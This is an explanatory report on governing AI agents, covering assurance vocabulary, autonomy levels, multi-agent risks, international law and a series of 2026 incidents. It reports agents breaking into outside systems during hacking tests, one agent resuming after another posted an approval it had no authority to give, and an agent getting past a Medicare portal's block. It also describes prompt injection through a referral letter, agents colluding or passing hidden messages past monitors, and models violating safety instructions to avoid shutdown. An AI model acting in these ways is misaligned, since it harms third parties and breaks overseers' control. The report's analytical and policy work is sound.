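# Governing AI agents and building global assurance for AI

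## What is an AI agent, and what does assurance mean?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. A person might ask one to book a trip, repair a faulty program or work through a company's unpaid invoices. AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements, and communicating that evidence to the people who need it. Assurance matters for agents because the people they act for, and the people they affect, did not build them and cannot inspect how they work. Governments, standards bodies and companies are writing rules for agents and looking for ways to check them, but they do not yet share a vocabulary.

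### From chatbot to agent

Most of the agents now in the news run on a large language model, the same kind of software that produces a chatbot's answers. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In a hospital, a chatbot could explain to a patient how to book an outpatient appointment, while an agent could read the doctor's referral, work out which clinic should see the patient, search that clinic's calendar, book an appointment and message the patient.

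The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists the parts that distinguish an agent from a simple language-model application. Both have a model, instructions that set out its role, and sometimes a memory of earlier exchanges. An agent also plans, meaning that the model produces a series of steps for the task, and it has tools, which are connections that let it write to a database, make a payment or control a device. The model calls a tool, gets a result and uses it to choose the next step. Developers usually add controls, such as limits on which records the agent can open or steps that a person must approve, and a log of what the agent did. Several agents can also work together in a multi-agent system, for instance with one agent calling on specialised others.

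These parts can give an agent's mistakes wider effects. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chatbot often does harm only once somebody acts on its answer, whereas an agent can do the harm directly. One of IMDA's examples is a medical appointment booked for the wrong date, which may affect the patient's health. Some errors of this sort are easy to undo, for example by moving the appointment, but nobody can unsend a message that told a patient to fast on the wrong day.

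IMDA acknowledges that no one has settled exactly where an agent begins. IAPS's *AI Agent Governance*, a guide from a policy research institute, emphasizes how little explicit instruction an agent needs about how to reach its goal. Staufer and colleagues, who catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, set four tests instead of choosing among existing definitions. An agent had to carry out most of a task without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer so that it could change things as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions and new but related tasks. They caution that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. They also left out products made for a single field, so their index would not include the hospital's scheduler,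 although it fits IMDA's description. Any statistic about "agents" depends a good deal on choices like these.

### Action space and autonomy

What an agent can do is separate from how freely it does it. IMDA calls the first the agent's action space, which consists of the tools, data and systems it can use and its permissions on each. A developer can confine an agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where nothing it does affects any other system, or connect it to the organisation's own databases and even to outside services. Permission to read allows much less than permission to write, so a scheduler that can only read the clinic calendar cannot damage it. Computer-use agents have some of the widest action spaces because they click and type in a browser or desktop as a person would, without needing a purpose-built connection to each system.

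Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to reach its goal. It depends partly on instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves less open than a request to use good judgement, and partly on how closely people take part. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement. For the scheduler they would look something like this:

| Human involvement | The scheduler at this level |
|---|---|
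| Agent proposes, human operates | A clerk reviews and approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | A clerk approves significant steps, such as writing to the calendar, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | A clerk steps in only at critical points or failures, such as the cancellation of a whole clinic |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nobody approves anything, though the hospital may go through the log afterwards |

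Staufer and colleagues use a similar scale with five levels, from L1, where the user directs and decides, to L5, where the user only watches. A single product can operate at several levels. Ordinary conversation with a chat assistant is L1, while a "deep research" request to the same assistant can run at L3 to L5. When a business builds an agent on a commercial platform, an employee configures it by hand at L1 or L2, sometimes with AI help. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5, and an incoming email or a database change can trigger it with nobody present.

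In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope of an agent's actions affects how much damage an error does, and its autonomy affects how likely an error is. The hospital can therefore reduce risk by limiting either one. It could let the scheduler choose freely among clinics but not let it cancel anything, or it could let the scheduler make any change to the calendar but have a clerk approve each one.

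### Who stands behind an agent

The scheduler involves at least five parties. A model developer trains the language model. An agent builder adds the instructions, tools and controls that turn the model into a scheduler, perhaps using another company's platform and tools maintained by others. "Developer" alone can mean either party. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and the clerks who work with it are its users. The patient does not build, deploy or use the agent but is affected by the results. One company can fill several roles, as when a technology firm trains a model, builds an agent on it and uses that agent in its own offices.

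Knowledge of the agent is divided among the parties in the chain. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so most builders work with a model they did not train. A company that runs a business platform cannot foresee every way its customers will use it, and the customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The patient is in the worst position to understand the agent. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, includes a table of who should help to show that an AI system deserves trust. The table gives roles to developers, executives, regulators and even journalists, but its entry for affected individuals is "N/A", with a remark that they need to understand enough about the system to exercise their rights.

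### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

CDEI traced the need for assurance to two problems. Someone has to find out reliably whether a system deserves trust, then communicate the finding to people who could not repeat the work themselves. When either step fails, people rely on a bad system or turn down a good one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers both, saying that assurance provides ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is.

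Assurance includes several narrower kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. An evaluation might measure how often the scheduler picks the wrong clinic, and verification might confirm the maker's claim that patient records never leave the hospital's servers. An audit is more formal. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the standard vocabulary of two international technical standards bodies, defines it as obtaining relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements fixed before the audit starts.

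ISO/IEC also sorts checks by who carries them out. First-party checks are a maker's checks on its own product. Second-party checks come from a buyer or user, or from a body that represents buyers, such as a central purchasing office. Third-party checks come from someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant's checks are still first-party if the maker controls the consultant's work.

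A check can end in a formal statement that the product or organisation fulfils the requirements. This statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and certification if a third party does. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in particular kinds of work. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so any "ISO certificate" comes from another body that did the examining.

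Writers on AI disagree about how auditing differs from assurance. In the Carnegie Mellon University paper *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow their distinction from business accounting. An audit examines outcomes, mostly after a system has gone into use, and looks for faults. Assurance examines the process of building the system as well as outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims to improve it. The UK government treats auditing as a relatively mature specialism within the wider assurance profession, with a particular role in independent checking, and does not distinguish the two by timing or purpose.

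If an assessor interviewed the scheduler's engineers during development and read the minutes of their safety meetings, Kim and colleagues would call that assurance. Brundage and colleagues, who write about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), count staff interviews and governance records as part of an audit, and want audits to follow a system through development and deployment. ISO/IEC's definition of an audit is also broad, since it covers management systems and processes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this wider usage but prefer "assurance" partly for its connotations, so the disagreement is more about the assessor's stance than about method. They and the UK government agree that auditing is one part of assurance. In DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), a review by a group of British regulators, providers of assurance services complained that there was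 no universally agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance.

### A hospital buys a scheduling agent

Suppose the hospital has found a scheduler it likes. An independent laboratory runs it on 1,000 mock referrals, and it books 970 correctly. The laboratory can conclude that this version of the agent, with these tools and instructions, got 97% of these cases right. If somebody set a target, the laboratory can also report whether the agent met it. The test does not show how the scheduler would cope with the hospital's own calendar and messier referrals, or how it will perform after the developer updates the model next month.

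A certifier compares the maker's practices with a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than how its product performs. The certifier may conclude that the company assigns responsibility for risks, records complaints and reviews changes before release. This is useful to know, but a well-run company can still sell a poor scheduler, and the certificate does not include the scheduler's success rate. ISO/IEC notes that such a certificate does not in itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it if the company stops meeting the requirements.

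An accreditation body then examines whether the certifier knows this kind of work, has no stake in the result and treats its clients consistently. It does not assess the scheduler or its maker. ISO explains that certifiers can choose whether to seek accreditation, so a certificate can be genuine even if nobody has checked the body that issued it. This practice is new for AI, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for those who certify AI management systems.

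A patient can still get an appointment on the wrong day even if all three findings are favourable and correct. Perhaps the hospital gave the agent permission to overwrite existing bookings when it installed the software. The laboratory and the certifier would not have seen that, and the accreditation body had no reason to look. The hospital has to check its own set-up or hire someone to do it, and IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do. The underlying model is another gap in the assurance. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the frontier model it builds on. The scheduler's maker may know no more about that model than the hospital does.

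### Why reading the published evidence is not enough

The hospital would find little about safety in what the companies publish. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Agents for business use were the worst documented, with 66% of entries empty. The researchers recorded only public information, so an empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test. They invited the companies to correct the record and got substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. In their view, voluntary reporting falls short and structured requirements may be necessary.

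More disclosure would help, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that it could ever be enough. Some of the evidence is confidential for good reason, including intellectual property and details of safeguards and weapons risks that could aid misuse. Readers can rarely tell from what companies publish under what conditions a test was run, whether the result applies to other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Only specialists with inside access can answer such questions, and their answers can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. How far to trust an audit therefore depends largely on how deep the auditors' access was, and Brundage and colleagues base their four proposed AI Assurance Levels on this idea.

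Several of these authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so the conclusion serves their interests. But CDEI had already argued in 2021 that first- and second-party checks would in many cases be insufficient without independent verification, because of the business interests of companies in the AI supply chain.

Hired assessors also struggle to get access. According to the UK government, companies withhold information because of commercial confidentiality, because they prioritise delivery, or because they fear that oversharing will expose their systems to attack. Providers told the DRCF that access is especially hard when the client bought its AI from another developer, as the hospital did. Some providers place their own staff in the client's team or arrange remote access. Others make sure the client's purchase contract with the developer gives assessors a right of access.

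## What can AI agents do for people, and what can go wrong across borders?

The evidence that agents are useful is strong in a few fields and thin in most others. The best evidence comes from work whose results a person or a machine can check quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that agents in automated chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of new materials more than tenfold. In software, the panel cites a study in which the length of certain tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel wrote in July that if that rate held, agents would soon finish jobs that take programmers days or weeks.

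Neither figure directly measures benefit. A system that finds materials ten times faster may not find ten times as many useful ones. In studies of this kind, researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and they count the task as within a system's reach if the system succeeds often enough, for instance in 80% of attempts. At that rate, a scheduler would get one appointment in five wrong, which would make it useless to a hospital.

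Software also suits agents unusually well. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain why in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. A program can check code automatically and errors show up early, which helps in training the model. A qualified person has to check legal work, however, and nobody can say for certain whether a long-range plan was the best one available.

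The Gradient researchers also asked marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups how they were using agents in mid-2026. Staff mostly used them for work that somebody could review afterwards, such as coding, research and arranging meetings. Agents that dealt with customers had much narrower jobs, such as turning submitted documents into structured records or answering questions from a handbook. In one of the more ambitious trials, Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, tested agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. But the researchers could not yet say how a highly autonomous agent would be useful to a company's customers.

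The panel's examples for public services and poorer countries are mostly of AI that advises a person. Radiologists have used it to detect breast cancer earlier, and front-line health workers in places with few resources give better care with tools in local languages. An agent could do some of the work itself. A rural clinic with one nurse might gain more from a scheduling agent than a city hospital with a booking office would, but the clinic would first need an electronic calendar, a reliable connection and a model that handles its patients' language. More generally, the panel says that access to AI brings unequal benefits without investment in data, skills and institutions, and that adoption in the global South lags far behind adoption in the North.

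Commerce between agents is mostly still to come. A traveller's agent could compare fares, deal with an airline's agent and rebook after a cancellation while the traveller slept. Consumers can already run broad, highly autonomous agents such as OpenClaw, and Reid and colleagues report that these agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. Organisations seldom deliberately connect agents to one another, so there is little such trade to measure.

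### How agents cause harm

The simplest failure is that an agent takes the wrong action. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes a short written request to a booking agent, which fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right. This time, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Neither agent broke a rule, but in other cases an agent violates its instructions. According to the UN panel, there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

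People can also misuse an agent that does exactly what they want. In September 2025 a Chinese hacking group used Anthropic's Claude to run much of a campaign against about 30 targets, including financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to Mint's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers misused Claude in first AI‑driven cyberattack*. Claude sometimes invented credentials or misidentified data, which must have slowed the hackers down, but it did work that would normally take a team of experts. Anthropic expects that groups with limited resources will be able to attempt complex operations they couldn't before.

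An outsider may not even need an account with the agent's maker to misuse the agent. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not reliably distinguish the two. Somebody could add a line to a referral letter telling the hospital's scheduling agent to cancel the other patients' appointments. If the agent complied, it would be using the hospital's permissions for someone who has none. Messages between agents carry the same risk, because an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as authorised.

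Ordinary errors spread along the same routes. Reid and colleagues describe a study in which Barrak tested a chain of agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same errors, so a second agent's approval may add little assurance. Many commercial agents depend on the same three model families, which makes this problem more serious.

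Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. Suppose two rival airlines each give a pricing agent the goal of raising profit. Each agent may learn that the other matches its price cuts, and both may settle on high fares without being told to. Reid and colleagues call this collusion because of its effects, without implying intent. They also warn of agents that coordinate through hidden messages that their human monitors cannot read.

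After any of these failures, it may be unclear who should answer for the damage. Each agent holds only part of the record, and some failures have no single faulty step. An agent may be a temporary copy that no longer exists when the inquiry starts, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter it. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for every agent. The hospital's scheduler involves at least five parties, each knowing a different part of the system, so the hospital would have to settle who is answerable before anything went wrong.

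### Why a team of agents may check less than one

Responsibility can also get lost among the agents themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

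The researchers set two goals that no program could meet together. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set held 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average would be $1,445. The agents knew both goals, and the researchers looked at which one the agents sacrificed.

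Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The ranking changed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from a test of a team on another task.

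To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often. Coders tended to stay within their own module and to ignore problems outside it, explain them away or leave them to somebody else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours explained the gap less well in the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it with only one model.

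Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. When the task was writing consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best with the one model that showed a clear gap.

The conflict between the goals was artificial, and all five models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the paper's authors and supported the work through its fellowship programme. The remedy is also risky, because a safety lead with permission to change everything can take a wider range of actions than any other coder on the team. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and that one that takes initiative outside it can do harm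 of its own.

### What changes at each boundary

In these experiments one organisation controlled every agent and could appoint a safety lead whenever it liked. That becomes harder once agents belong to different owners. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least common governance that binds any two agents dealing with each other. They call the tiers singular governance, federated governance and open environments. For the hospital, they might look like this:

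| | Within one organisation | Between known organisations | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The scheduler works with the hospital's own billing agent | The scheduler works with an insurer's agent on a shared platform | The scheduler meets an agent that nobody at the hospital knows |
| Basis of trust | The hospital set up both agents | Both owners accepted the same rules | Each side verifies the other or treats it as untrusted |
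| Who can apply controls | The hospital | Each owner for its own agent, and the platform for the shared rules | Each owner for its own agent, and whoever maintains public standards and infrastructure |
| What is new | Miscommunication and cascading errors | Conflicting incentives and doubt about how the other agent behaves | Unidentifiable counterparts and effects across large populations of agents |

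The risks accumulate from left to right, while the hospital's power to deal with them shrinks. If the billing agent misreads a booking, the hospital can change the format of the message, read both agents' logs and switch either one off. It can't switch off the insurer's agent, and may need a contract even to see that agent's log. The insurer might also gain from the error. With an agent on the open internet, there may be no contract and no known owner to complain to.

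An organisation can misjudge its own tier. For example, a hospital that built its scheduler to talk to patients may assume it controls every agent involved, but a patient who books through an AI browser brings in an agent that someone else controls.

### The incidents of 2026

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the outer tiers by choosing to operate there. During 2026, however, several of the largest AI companies discovered that their agents had reached outside systems without anyone choosing to send them there. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability, which developers run before releasing a model.

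| Developer | Outside systems reached | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of two other services, July | Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three unnamed organisations, from April | Anthropic reported it on 30 July |
| OpenAI | One unnamed organisation's website | OpenAI reported it on 4 August |
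| Meta | One unnamed company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | Three unnamed companies, May | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked |
| OpenAI | An Australian government health statistics portal, June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September, and the prime minister told the public two weeks later |

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. They ran on several models, including an unreleased one, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test.

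The agents were looking for answers to the test, but their efforts did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI's account of 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left each other messages, shared what they found and divided up the work. Some declined to take part. One stopped because the action looked unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted an approval it had no authority to give.

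OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the company opened a security incident, repaired the affected service and then restarted the tests. It linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. OpenAI then isolated the model most responsible and delayed some of its training. It also worked with outside advisers, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. After these reports, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

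OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison.

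The mistake was in a test environment built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models for several developers. The incidents at Meta and Google, and the one that OpenAI reported on 4 August, also happened in tests involving Irregular. Anthropic described the fault as a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, attributed it to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular said that the incident at Meta involved no escape from a sealed environment and no sophisticated hacking. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account.

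Critics in the industry see many of these events as plain security lapses, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). But the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote in a letter to Meta of 7 August that in each case the models had planned and carried out an attack without specific direction. That overstates the Anthropic case, since the test told the models to break into something. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so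 a faulty set-up cannot explain that incident.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited four Australian government websites. It used three of them as a member of the public would. The fourth, a statistics portal for the public health insurance programme Medicare, blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way in, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the government has no indication that it saw personal information. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). OpenAI notified the government twelve weeks later by emailing a public mailbox. A taskforce is now examining, among other things, how Australian law treats unauthorised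 access that nobody intended.

In late September, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models, ABC News reports. Anthropic had paused its hacking tests and resumed them with stricter rules for outside testers.

There have probably been more incidents than the ones we know about. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government also missed the intrusion, and that its investigators are trying to find out why. Most of the other cases came to light because a developer or its contractor reviewed the records, or because a journalist asked.

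### Why one country cannot contain these risks

Two international groups of scientists warned of trouble before July's disclosures or in the same month. One warning came in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, which is backed by more than 30 countries. According to a summary by Reid and colleagues, the report found that people have fewer opportunities to step in when an agent fails, and that interactions between agents add further risks. The UN panel also warns of new risks from such interactions, and reports a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. The agreement between the two groups is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Yoshua Bengio is the report's first author and also co-chairs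 the panel.

The panel adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Other countries depend largely on systems they can't build or inspect. Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI could search its agents' records for visits to other Australian sites.

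The United States is better placed because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all American. An American law on containing tests and reporting intrusions could have covered every incident in the table. Some useful steps therefore don't require a treaty. But American law would not bind a Chinese developer in the same way, and it would be hard to enforce against people who download a model and run it abroad. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones that anybody can download, to match the abilities of its own soon. In August the Trump administration told developers that its planned voluntary testing scheme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

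Competition makes it even harder for a country to act alone. If it requires its companies to test slowly and carefully, a rival's companies may overtake them. Anthropic wants an industry-wide mechanism for slowing development when safety requires it, and says this would take coordination between companies and governments and a way to verify compliance. Anthropic has an obvious interest in not slowing down alone, but the difficulty is still real.

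A country can adopt some defences without other countries' consent. Australia's minister for government services has asked for the Medicare statistics to move to a newer and better-protected platform. Australia could also penalise a company with Australian customers that took twelve weeks to report an intrusion. It has much less power over a developer that does no business there, or over someone who runs a downloaded agent from a third country.

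## Which international rules already apply to AI agents?

No treaty in force deals specifically with AI agents, but a good deal of older law applies to what they do. For example, the law that bars a government from sabotaging a neighbour's power grid also bars it from using an agent to do so. *AI Agents and Global Governance* (Dias, 2025) examines more broadly how far general international tools can deal with the cross-border harms and human rights problems that agents may cause. Dias wrote the paper for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups.

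Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* covers three kinds of tool. Binding law consists of treaties and custom, meaning practices that states follow because they accept them as law. Non-binding norms are recommendations, such as the UN's voluntary norms for how states behave online, which promote cooperation and the protection of critical infrastructure. These norms apply to any agent that acts online. Accountability mechanisms hold a state responsible for a breach, for instance through an international court, sanctions by the injured state or a decision of the UN Security Council.

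These rules already exist, which is an advantage because rival powers would have to agree on any new ones. But Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* acknowledges that enforcement is weak and liability unclear. The details of the rules determine how much they would help someone harmed by an agent.

### When an agent's act counts as a state's own

The general rules on when a state is responsible date from 2001 and appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Conduct must breach one of the state's obligations, such as the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. It must also be attributable to the state, which means that the law treats it as the state's own. The main routes to attribution would apply to agents roughly like this:

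| Who acts | When the act counts as the state's | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A state organ | When it acts in its official capacity, even against orders | A defence ministry's agent enters a foreign network |
| A body with delegated government powers | When it uses those powers, even against orders | A contractor's agent processes visas for a government |
| A private person or group | When it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A hacking group runs an agent on a ministry's orders |
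| Anyone else | When the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government claims a private agent's attack as its own |

The rules for attributing conduct to a state were written with people in mind, and lawyers disagree about whether they cover software. Just Security's summary treats agents' actions as not directly attributable to a state. By contrast, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that when a state organ uses an autonomous system, the organ's conduct is the state's conduct, regardless of what carried out the individual action.

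*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on agents that governments deploy, traces the doubt to the official commentary on the 2001 rules, under which a state acts only when a person or group of people has acted or failed to act. That doesn't require a human to perform every step, and an official will normally have chosen the agent, given it a goal and switched it on. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the scholar Jaemin Lee is more sceptical and thinks AI systems may eventually exceed human control so far that holding their owners responsible becomes problematic.

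For today's agents, Nayak and colleagues have the better argument. Otherwise, a ministry that must answer for an official who disobeys orders could escape responsibility by replacing the official with software. A state may also be responsible before it deploys a system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* extends responsibility to failures during development or purchase, when a state should make sure that the system complies with international law.

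The 2001 rules excuse a state for failing to meet an obligation if an unforeseen event beyond its control made doing so materially impossible. The excuse does not apply if the state helped to cause the situation or had assumed the risk. A ministry that knowingly released an unpredictable agent would therefore struggle to rely on it, even if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

Attributing an operation to a government is much harder when the government works through a private group. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice required the government to have "effective control" of the operation. As Nayak and colleagues explain, financing a group, equipping it and even selecting its targets did not meet that test. Giving hackers money and a powerful model would probably not meet it either.

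Most agents belong to companies with no such link to a government. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* do not cover the responsibility of companies and other non-state bodies. Nobody has reported that US officials told OpenAI's agent to enter Australia's Medicare statistics portal, so on the known facts the intrusion was not an act of the United States.

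### The duty to prevent harm abroad

A state can still break international law by failing to do enough about a private agent. Under the duty of due diligence, it must make a reasonable effort to stop activities on its territory from harming other states. A state that makes this effort has met its duty even if harm occurs.

The duty is much older than computing. García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* summarises a June 2026 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights traces it to two cases. In *Trail Smelter*, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged land in the United States. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in its waters. The court inferred from the circumstances that Albania must have known about the mines, though it did not find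 that Albania had laid them.

Attribution is easier under this duty. Schmid and Erceiş (2023) argue in *The Attribution of Omissions* that it is far more straightforward than states seem to realise, because the conduct in question is the state's own omission. Nobody has to show that the company or its agent was acting for the government.

It is less certain that the duty covers everything an agent might do. Just Security's summary says only that international law "arguably" imposes it. The commentary on a separate set of draft rules about cross-border harm refers to physical consequences, and an agent that corrupts a database may cause none. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes Dias's reply that most states that have addressed the question accept the duty for online harm as well, though this leaves out the states that have said nothing.

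A state must also have known about the risk, or be in a position where it should have known. According to García Salamanca, the High Commissioner thinks states can't claim ignorance of risks that scientists have already documented. The UN report is not binding and deals with human rights rather than damage to foreign companies, but the same reasoning would apply to this year's intrusions. Before July 2026, a government could have called an agent's escape from a test a largely theoretical risk. Several developers have since acknowledged real cases, so governments will find it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

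The duty has little force before harm happens. Under the 2001 rules, a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government could let its companies test dangerous agents without supervision and not breach that obligation until an agent caused harm abroad.

### What governments owe to people

Human rights treaties protect individuals, including those in a state's own territory. The two main UN covenants, on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, require a state not to violate people's rights and to protect them from violations by others. If a public hospital's AI scheduling agent leaked patients' records, the state might have violated their privacy. If a private clinic's agent did so, the patients would have to show that the state had failed to protect them, perhaps by lacking an adequate privacy law. According to Just Security's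 summary, these duties arguably also extend beyond a state's borders.

The High Commissioner wants states to assess the effects of AI on human rights continuously, from design to use. García Salamanca reports that a state may have to do without a system for policing, welfare, migration or military use if it cannot adequately assess or reduce the system's risks. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* highlights the report's point that governments often buy AI from private companies under rules that may contain no strong human rights standards. A public hospital could follow every purchasing rule and still buy an AI scheduler that nobody had assessed for its effect on patients' privacy.

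Companies have a weaker kind of duty, and no international court will hear a claim that a company neglected it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights in its operations and business relationships. The UN Global Compact's *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) explains that this includes looking for risks to workers, communities and users when designing, deploying or adopting technology. The UN General Assembly's resolution on digital technologies distinguishes the "obligations" of states from the "responsibilities" of businesses.

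### Principles, a code and a treaty for AI

Governments have also written international texts specifically for AI. The four best known do not single out agents, but all are broad enough to include them.

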